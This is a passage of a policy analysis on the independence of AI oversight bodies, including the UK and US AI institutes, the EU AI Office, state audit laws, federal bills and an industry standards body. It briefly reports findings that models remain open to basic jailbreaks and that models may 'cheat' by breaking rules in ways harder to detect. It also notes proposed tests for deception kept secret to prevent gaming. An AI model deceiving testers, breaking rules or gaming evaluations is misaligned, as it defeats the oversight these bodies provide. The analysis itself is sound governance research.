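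Labour had planned to give the institute more independence from ministers. In late 2024 ministers said an AI bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The bill never appeared, and there was still no progress on it under Burnham in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

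Ministers have not ruled out a law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August that he would consider regulation to force testing if it helped keep the public safe. In October he announced plans to amend a cyber security bill, partly to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the plans, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

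In a November 2026 report, a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and listed ten weaknesses in the current safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to access models. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a system in which ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules and could delay or prohibit a model's release.

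The committee's plan would make enforcement more independent but might leave the institute inside a ministry. This could be justified, because developers may speak more openly to testers who can't punish them, and elected ministers should arguably decide how much risk the public bears. But the regulator would rely on the institute's evidence, so ministers could influence the regulator by controlling what the institute studies and reports.

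### Critical findings from an unprotected institute

The British institute has published findings that AI companies would be unlikely to welcome. In May 2024 it reported that every model it had tested remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It didn't name the models, so readers couldn't tell which companies had made them.

More recently, the institute has studied what it calls cheating, when a model acts outside its task or breaks rules testers have told it about. It found that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve, especially in cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

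These publications are good evidence that a body without formal independence can criticise the firms whose models it tests, but weaker evidence that it is independent of ministers. This is because British ministers didn't build the models, and warnings about AI strengthen the case for an institute they are proud of. Publishing a finding that embarrassed the government, or threatened an investment it wanted, would be much stronger evidence.

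The institute also needs companies to keep giving it models after it criticises them. Narayan has called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique", something it shares only with the United States. But the institute has no legal right to that access, and a company can withdraw it at any time.

The institute's access to new models failed in September 2026 for a reason that had little to do with its findings. The Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A British official confirmed the request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but had already gone without Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave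 no public reason for withholding Mythos, so it is unclear whether the company or the US government made that decision.

By 12 October the institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The interruption lasted only a few weeks, but it exposed a weakness that Gilardi's index can't measure, because the institute's head, budget and rules stayed the same.

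The promised law would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could require companies to submit a model for testing before they sell it in Britain, which would make it harder for them to refuse for commercial reasons. But if American rules forbade a company to share the model, it would have to break one country's rules or delay its British release. Britain would then also need an agreement with the American government.

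### Why the two institutes fared differently

The American record fits the single-founder prediction well. The administration that founded the institute left it without lasting protection, as Howell and Lewis's findings on agencies created by executive action would suggest, and the next administration changed its mandate without asking Congress. That second administration later removed one director within days and renamed the institute again, so the institute was exposed to the administration in office as well as to a change of government.

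Even so, the Trump administration didn't close the institute. MacKenzie credits bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. An unprotected body can survive under a new government that finds it useful, but it may have to do different work.

After the 2024 election, Labour ministers could have closed or redirected Britain's institute without a new law, just as Trump could with the American one in 2025. They mostly continued the Conservatives' work. The rules protecting the institutes were about equally weak in both countries, so they can't explain why the results differed. The difference probably arose because Labour largely agreed with the founders about what the institute was for, while Trump's administration did not.

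The prediction concerns a successor government's power to change an institute, whether or not it wants to, so the British experience doesn't contradict it. It does show that researchers can't use a body's survival alone to judge how well it is protected. A British government that wanted faster releases and fewer warnings could redirect the institute as easily as Lutnick redirected the American one.

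## Do AI oversight bodies created by negotiated laws get more independence?

Negotiated laws have done more to free AI overseers from AI companies than from politicians. The European Commission can demand access to an AI model, which the American and British AI institutes cannot do, but the EU's AI Office is part of the Commission's staff. In the United States, most state laws and federal bills put oversight under officials who answer to a governor or the president, and some let developers choose their own auditors. Nearly all of these bodies are too new to have faced a serious test, so the evidence comes mainly from their rules.

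### The European AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the EU's AI Office alone, but the office's powers come from a negotiated law, the AI Act. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the act did not include an AI Office. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add one as an independent EU body with its own legal personality. Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023 that left out the independent body. The following month, while the act was waiting for its final votes, the Commission set up an AI Office inside its own digital department, by a decision that needed nobody else's consent.

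The office lost its independence in these negotiations but gained power. In Parliament's version, it would mostly have advised and coordinated national authorities. The final act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which it exercises through the AI Office. EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can hand to an outside agency, which may also have made a separate body less attractive.

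The member states gained some influence too. The Commission had wanted to chair the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. Under the final act, one of those representatives chairs it, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The office has to consult the board before evaluating a model, but the board can't order an evaluation or block one.

The act also created a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. The experts can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. McCubbins and colleagues would call this a fire alarm, since officials don't have to spot every danger themselves. But the Commission chooses the experts and can decide not to act on an alert.

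Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

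Of the four checks, the office therefore does best on access. It does worst on appointments and money, because the Commission chooses its head and sets its staff numbers. The result on who can change the office is mixed. The Commission could reorganise it with another decision, but changing its powers would take a new law, which the Commission would have to propose and Parliament and the member states would have to accept.

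No national minister can dismiss the head of the AI Office, and the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. But commissioners have other aims, such as building up Europe's AI industry and avoiding trade disputes. In September 2025, according to press reports, the Commission delayed a competition fine against Google for several days because its trade commissioner had objected. It then fined the company €2.95 billion. The AI Office is open to the same kind of pressure because it is part of the Commission. The separate body that Parliament wanted would have been less exposed to it.

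### Four state laws

A bill in an American state normally needs approval from both chambers of the legislature and the governor. Democrats controlled all three in New York, California and Illinois when those states passed their AI oversight laws, so much of the bargaining took place within one party.

Bargaining can change a law considerably, even within one party. Two Democratic legislators, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The technology industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, asked for changes that scaled it back. She signed it that December after legislators agreed to adopt her changes the following year. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it creates an office in the state's Department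 of Financial Services to oversee them. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*. The governor chooses the department's head, so the office has little formal independence from her.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the RAISE Act around the time Hochul signed it, though they also asked for a federal law. But a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against Bores in his run for Congress. A company's public support for a law may therefore not reflect what the people who run it want.

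California passed SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers, in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed it shortly after legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. Legislators returned to outside audits in 2026 with two more laws. SB 813, written by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for recognising independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, written by assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

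Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the California and Illinois laws with those of other states. The table also includes New York.

| Law | What it creates | Do developers have to take part? | Who approves the auditors |
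|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, from 2027 | The office oversees developers itself |
| California SB 813 | State recognition for IVOs, by 2028 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | A register that AI auditors must join by 2029 | No, the duty falls on auditors | Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits of catastrophic risk, from 2028 | Yes | No state body |

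California and Illinois have each adopted half of a working audit system. California will check whether a verifier is competent and independent, but no developer has to hire one. Illinois requires audits by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of the companies, but its law doesn't assign anyone to approve them. Developers will presumably choose their own, so an auditor could satisfy the law by owning no shares in a developer and still depend on that developer for next year's contract.

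Under a law passed in May 2026, Connecticut can select up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) for a voluntary pilot programme. Companies that pass verification can use the result as evidence if someone sues them, which gives them a reason to seek verification but also to look for the most lenient IVO.

Neither California law protects the approving agency from the governor, who appoints its head. Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws, but he leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could slow that work without the legislature's approval.

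On 18 November Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts, who want the state to set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let officials order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, Random Lengths News reports. If the legislature agrees, California's verifiers will no longer depend on developers volunteering, but they will still need funding that developers don't control.

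### How independent verification would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a more complete system, in which several bodies check each other. A designation body would license verifiers for particular kinds of work, so a firm licensed to assess AI tutors in schools would need separate approval to assess a model's hacking skills. The designation body would inspect some evaluations at random, along with those that had serious consequences or drew credible complaints. It could revoke licences but wouldn't evaluate models itself.

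A verifier would write a plan before each evaluation, listing the evidence it needed, and the designation body would check that the request was proportionate. The developer could object and offer an alternative. If the two sides couldn't agree, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. A verifier that still lacked essential information could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

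These rules would give a private verifier better access than CAISI, the American government's institute, has now. The developer and the designation body would get the verifier's full report, and so would the relevant regulator or court if the developer had to correct something. The public would get only a short statement of what the verifier had tested, the overall result and its limits, along with anonymous findings combined from many evaluations.

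Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the verifier for each job and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of its findings. Verifiers couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluated. The fund would keep a reserve for second opinions, which neither the developer nor the original verifier could veto.

The main argument for such a fund is that it stops developers from shopping for a favourable result. Suppose each of five verifiers has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer that can quietly try one after another has a 67 per cent chance of getting a pass from at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵). If the administrator assigns a single verifier, the chance is 20 per cent.

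Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one could go to another.

A common fund does much less to prevent mistakes that verifiers share. Suppose all five verifiers use the same tests and hire people from the same few companies, so if one misses a danger, they all do. The chance of a wrong pass is then 20 per cent whether the developer or the administrator chooses the verifier. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the small group of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors, and that the two groups often think alike about AI risks.

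Developers can also influence which questions verifiers ask. Kalkar and colleagues object that most American proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks, which they see as the developers' agenda. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But California's legislators had used nearly the same figures in SB 53 in 2025, so this focus may not have come from companies. Kalkar and colleagues want to extend verification to everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and would probably benefit from a larger market.

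Companies couldn't withhold their fees from the fund, but they could still lobby for lower ones, which could leave verifiers underpaid and with less time to find problems. The administrator would also be part of the designation body, although under separate management. Whoever appointed that body's leaders might therefore influence which verifiers got licences and which got work.

The trial in Gujarat is a closer precedent for the fund than the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies. Companies must pay a fee that funds the Board's inspectors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The Gujarat trial assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common pool.

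The accounting board also shows that secure funding doesn't protect a body from politicians. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members, and in July 2025, six months after Trump returned to office, the commission's new chairman pushed out the board's chair. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield the designation body from political changes, but their system's protections against political interference are much less developed than its detailed protections against companies.

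### Who would control a federal overseer?

After the November 2026 elections, any new federal law will probably need support from both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will control both chambers from January 2027, but the Republican president can veto their bills. If every member votes, Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House to override a veto.

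Several bills were already in Congress before the election. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among its original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require the largest developers to hire IVOs, which the Commerce Department would license. The American AI Security Act, by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would instead send models to the National Security Agency (NSA), according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

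A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, exists only as an outline, which Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published on 19 November. The act would require safety plans and incident reports, with fines for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

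| Proposal | Who would control the overseer | Who would check the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Licensed IVOs that developers hire |
| American AI Security Act | The president, through the Defense Department | The NSA |
| SAFE AI Act outline | The sponsors' announcement does not say | Outside evaluators |

Neither bill would make the overseer independent of the president. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't protect the head of a powerful new commission from dismissal, but the bills' sponsors haven't proposed a commission. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary for AI security, who would write the rules and license the verifiers. The president can also dismiss the NSA's director, as Trump did in April 2025.

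The two bills differ more in how independent of developers they would make oversight. NSA staff wouldn't need developers' money or consent, and developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. But the public might learn little about what an intelligence agency found, or whether a president had asked it to treat a favoured company leniently.

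The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A president who wanted quick releases could therefore get them by leaving the agency short of staff, without overruling its experts.

### How the FRONTIER Act would treat verifiers

The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, whose independence depends on both the developer that hires them and their licence. The verification requirement would apply only to developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Each would hire its own verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*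 (2026).

The threat of losing its licence might keep a verifier honest. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and that the developer had failed to fix it, so it would have a reason to report problems in writing.

Whether leniency is profitable for a verifier depends on how often officials check its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critical report has a 30 per cent chance of costing a verifier a client worth $20 million, an expected loss of $6 million. If the verifier's licence is worth $200 million, leniency is more profitable unless it carries more than a 3 per cent chance of losing the licence. An under secretary who rarely checked verifiers' work would give them more reason to please clients than to protect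 their licences.

Fathom, an American group that promotes independent verification, welcomes competition between verifiers because it expects competition to make them keep improving their methods. That could happen if an administrator gave the most work to the most reliable verifiers. But when developers hire the verifiers, the verifiers may compete to please them instead.

Other parts of the bill would favour developers whoever held office. The under secretary could raise, but not lower, the spending, revenue and computing thresholds that bring a developer under the law. The commerce secretary could suspend a model in an emergency, but only for 45 days at first and 90 days after a final finding, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. These limits would stop a president from using emergency orders to punish a disfavoured company, but would also make it harder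 to stop a dangerous model when the evidence was uncertain.

The bill would give Congress a source of information outside the president's control. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. The office couldn't punish anyone, but a critical report would make a problem harder for an administration to ignore.

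The two parties disagree most openly about state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting, and the summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Developers would then answer mainly to one federal overseer. If a president weakened that overseer, no state could fill the gap in those areas.

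Trahan has since proposed a rewrite that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She released a summary on 19 November but no bill text. The new version would also require audits of how AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want a federal minimum that states can exceed. If there were several overseers, the others would remain in place even if an administration gained control of one.

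The rewrite may suit Democrats better, but Trahan could lose a Republican partner just as her party starts to need Republican votes. A similar disagreement hurt the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. In June, Trahan and Obernolte proposed writing CAISI into law and authorising $100 million a year for it, ten times what Congress had been providing (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). That draft would also have overridden some state laws for three years. The leaders of a House commission on AI, including Democrat Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

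### What divided government makes likely

Research on American agencies supports only a weak prediction about the new Congress. Lewis estimates that divided government starts to increase insulation when the opposition holds somewhere between 57 and 63 per cent of House seats, and the Democrats will hold about 60 per cent. Corrigan and Revesz found that a larger opposition majority in the Senate makes independence more likely, which suggests somewhat more protection. But both studies used agencies founded when Congress could still offer removal protection, so their results may not apply to the new Congress.

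The parties' expectations about the 2028 presidential election may matter more. Democrats distrust Trump's appointees, but if they expect to win the presidency, they have less reason to weaken a future president's control. They may prefer protections that work immediately, such as a duty to publish test results or keeping state laws in force. Republicans who fear losing in 2028 have reason to limit what the next administration can do to developers. A compromise could therefore put many procedural limits on the overseer without making it independent of the president.

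It is also quite possible that no law will pass. As an invented example, suppose the strictness of AI oversight runs from 0 to 100, Congress wants 70 and the president wants 20. If developers now face requirements of 10, both would prefer a new law at 29 to no law. But if state laws already hold developers to 40, the president would accept only a looser law and Congress only a stricter one, so they can't agree.

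If this holds in practice, stronger state laws make a federal bargain harder, because Democrats have more to lose from overriding them. Deadlock would leave most oversight to New York, California and Illinois, and leave CAISI without a statute or the power to demand a model from its developer.

Trump's position on mandatory testing adds to the difficulty. His June 2026 executive order expressly avoids requiring developers to get a licence or permission before releasing a model, MeriTalk reports, but the American AI Security Act would impose something close to that requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says there are openings for legislation because both parties support parts of it, but that its scope and timing are uncertain.

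Some Democrats don't want to wait for the new Congress. Lieu hopes to pass his AI Kill Switch Act, which he wrote with Republican Nathaniel Moran, before the current one ends. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system after certain serious incidents. That power would also belong to the president's cabinet.

Pressure from outside Congress could still help the two sides agree. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked senators to let the government set binding standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further, according to ARI (2026). OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act the same month. It had not previously supported a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

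Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November, proposing independent safety testing and government authority to block unsafe models (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Republicans may find mandatory testing easier to vote for if large developers accept it. Developers that help pass a law will also have a say in its details, and they care a great deal about whether they can hire their own verifiers or must accept assigned ones.

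### Australia's planned regulator

Australia may be able to create a regulator with less bargaining. The Labor government that announced the plan on 10 November 2026 controls the House of Representatives, and in Australia's parliamentary system no president from another party can veto the law. Labor still needs Senate votes from either the opposition or smaller parties such as the Greens.

A government that can choose which party to negotiate with may not have to concede much. Suppose we score how strict the requirements on developers are. Current requirements score 10, the government wants 50, the Greens want 80 and the opposition wants 25. The opposition would reject 50 because 10 is closer to what it wants. The Greens would accept 50 because it is much closer than 10 to what they want. If the Greens' votes are enough, the government can get its first choice, even though the law formally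 needs another party's consent.

The Greens could ask for more than strict rules in return for their votes. They might want parliament to help choose the regulator's head, or a fixed budget that ministers can't easily cut. Whether they would insist depends on how much they distrust the government's appointees and whether they would vote against a law they mostly like.

In Australia, the communications minister alone appoints the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online harms. Appointments to the national competition regulator need the support of the federal government and most state and territory governments. Requiring the same support for appointments to an AI oversight body would make it harder for one minister to install a loyal head, but states that hoped to attract AI companies might push for someone lenient.

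The plan looks stronger on independence from developers, who couldn't lawfully refuse an independent evaluation. But the government hasn't published a draft law, so it's unclear who would choose and pay the evaluators, or whether the Australian AI Safety Institute would stay under a minister's control.

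## How independent can a body founded by the leading AI companies be?

A body founded by the leading AI companies could be fairly independent of the president and of any single company, but it would struggle to act against an interest all its founders share. Independence here mostly means being independent of the companies it supervises, which are also its founders. These companies already have one joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, and three of them are planning a stronger one.

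### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral.

The Frontier Model Forum's member companies fund it and run it through an executive board. According to the forum's *Our purpose*, they also planned an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to help guide its priorities. Advisers who think the companies are wrong can tell them so but can't outvote them.

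The forum can require very little of its members. Its founders described it as one way to discuss safety and act on it together, and it can't inspect a model, fine a member or delay a release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the members promised to publish safety frameworks, but each company writes its own framework and judges whether it has followed it.

The forum's most independent project is probably the AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research and evaluations. According to Longterm Wiki, the founding companies and several philanthropic donors put in more than $10 million, and the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, initially ran the fund. An outside administrator makes it harder for a company to steer money away from critical researchers. But the fund is only about as large as one year of CAISI's budget, and its researchers still need a developer's permission to study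 an unreleased model.

The founders never gave the forum the job of policing them, so it would be unfair to call it captured for not doing so.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He asked the United States to establish a standards body like FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry.

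The body would set benchmark scores that define a frontier model. Any company whose model reached those scores would share its new models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Companies would share models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies if the risks became serious enough.

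Hassabis expects the companies to help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Writing its own tests would make the body less dependent on the companies' expertise, if it could afford the staff.

The essay doesn't explain who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the companies decided, they could keep the reviews voluntary for as long as they liked.

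It is also unclear how much of the board would be independent. The essay says only that the board "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives. The idea of an independent majority comes from Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which is based on an interview with Hassabis.

Even an independent majority might not control the rules. Suppose the board has six independent experts, three company representatives, one government official and one open-source developer. The experts can win any ordinary vote. But if changing the rules takes eight of the eleven votes, the three company representatives need only one ally to block a change. An expert who wants a second term also has a reason to please whoever decides on reappointments.

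The companies had their own reason to want such a body. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Anthropic had to disable both worldwide and spent about two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call".

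A standards body would give developers a more predictable process, but TechCentral points out that the government would keep its export-control powers, so a president could still stop a model that had passed every test.

### From federal backing to a private plan

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began holding working-group meetings in July and had held several by mid-September, according to press reports relayed in etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said the leading companies had to create a safety standards body even if the government didn't back one. The White House's draft order stalled, and the companies went ahead with a private plan.

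The public evidence for this plan varies in quality. Many of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in September.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Hassabis wants an industry-funded testing body with federal oversight | Hassabis, in his own essay |
| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI, in a public statement |
| The leading companies should act even without the government | Altman, in public |
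| The body's tentative name, timetable and lack of government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| Its planned tasks and possible leaders | Unnamed sources |
| The White House drafted an order that stalled | Unnamed sources |

The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In September, the unnamed sources expected it to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. An October report that it had launched remains unconfirmed, so SAFA may still be only a plan.

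According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before their release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also certify auditors and work out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises.

The working group hasn't settled whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members doubt that CAISI, a government institute, has the resources to test the most advanced models, and they want tests beyond CAISI's. If SAFA only writes standards, CAISI will still produce much of the evidence about dangerous models. But if SAFA takes over the testing, officials may come to rely on evidence from a body the developers fund.

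OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also backs Appia, a separate effort to turn international standards into practical checks. Unless the different bodies agree on who decides what, a developer might be able to cite whichever result suits it best.

The reported candidates to lead SAFA come from both main American parties. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI until June, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. The working group has also discussed former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026) reports that the companies contacted Krishnan and Prabhakar about the chief executive's job. According to 李, however, they hadn't yet approached all the candidates.

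A famous leader could be hard for the companies to pressure, even if she had no protection from being removed. If a former secretary of state resigned because the companies had suppressed a report, it would embarrass them far more than an unknown manager's resignation would. But she would depend on her technical staff to tell her what the report should contain.

The possible science advisers know the technology better. One is Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Another is Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But if appointed, he would have ties both to one of SAFA's founders and to the government institute whose work SAFA might share.

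### Applying the four checks

The current plan makes it difficult for one company to install a head loyal to itself, because the other two would probably object. But all three will presumably prefer someone they find easy to work with. No public account explains who could dismiss the head, or who would choose the next one.

SAFA's funding would be less secure than FINRA's, since no law would make developers join or pay. Suppose three companies split its $90 million budget equally, and one leaves because of a critical report. The other two would each have to pay $45 million instead of $30 million, or SAFA would have to cut its spending by a third. The founders could reduce this risk by paying several years' fees in advance.

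SAFA's mandate would be better protected from politicians than that of CAISI or the British institute, because no president or minister could rewrite it. The president could still put pressure on SAFA's founders. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman Trump can dismiss, disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. There is no evidence that the investigation is related to SAFA, but companies under investigation may be reluctant to let their standards body criticise the administration.

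SAFA could do best on access, because its founders own the models and could sign contracts that give its testers much more access than CAISI gets. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic has promised its evaluators the same access as employees. But access is less useful without the right to publish, since a developer that could delay or edit SAFA's reports would still control what the public learned. Stan notes that the plan doesn't yet set out any enforcement powers.

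### Fear of a rival's accident

The founders have some reason to want SAFA to be strict with each of them. In a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies. A company that tests carefully can lose customers to a rival that takes shortcuts, and it may also suffer if the rival's model causes an accident.

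Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety test costs each of three companies $100 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident with its model by one percentage point. An accident costs the company responsible $5 billion and each of the other two $4 billion, because customers and governments lose confidence in all of them. People outside the three companies lose another $50 billion.

No company would run the test alone, since it would pay $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. If all three ran it, each would also avoid an expected loss of $40 million from each rival's model, for a total of $130 million. The founders would therefore agree to make the test compulsory. But a company could still save money by secretly skipping it, so they would also want an overseer that could detect this.

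The founders would reject the test if it cost $200 million, because each would gain only $130 million. Yet running it on one model would prevent an expected $630 million in losses, most of them to outsiders. With only these founders, SAFA could be stricter than any of them would be alone but still much more lenient than the public would want.

Rivalry could also help SAFA find problems, since each company has experts who could spot a competitor's weaknesses. Musk has proposed that developers test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Developers would probably look hard for faults in a competitor's model, but they might also learn each other's secrets, or test less strictly if the competitor would soon be testing them.

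### Shared interests and the cartel charge

The founders have shared interests in the cost of testing, legal liability and new competitors. All three companies would save money if SAFA asked for fewer tests. They might also prefer that SAFA not publish a finding that a safeguard they all use doesn't work, because people harmed by any of their models could cite the finding in court.

Strict rules can also suit the founders if newcomers find them harder to meet. A testing programme that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $100 million. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) makes the same point about start-ups and open-source developers, which lack the big companies' lawyers and security teams. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most small firms. But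 a start-up would lose the exemption once its model caught up with the founders' models, just as it became a serious competitor.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them and whose interests they protected, The Straits Times reported. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has his own interest in the argument. But he doesn't seem to object to outside testing as such, since Cohere signed the Paris call in November, and its signatories agree to some independent testing. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, while Google and Meta had not, according to BetaKit.

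In a cartel, rivals agree to limit competition, for example by fixing prices or holding back products. A shared safety test doesn't have to do either, but a coordinated slowdown comes closer because the companies would be agreeing to delay better models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers can coordinate on safety standards. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

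Antitrust law can also prevent cooperation that would benefit the public. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may stop companies from testing models together or sharing information about risks. A leading developer quoted in Lawfare expects to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably do the same, but the pause may never happen if its lawyers warn that any such agreement could be illegal.

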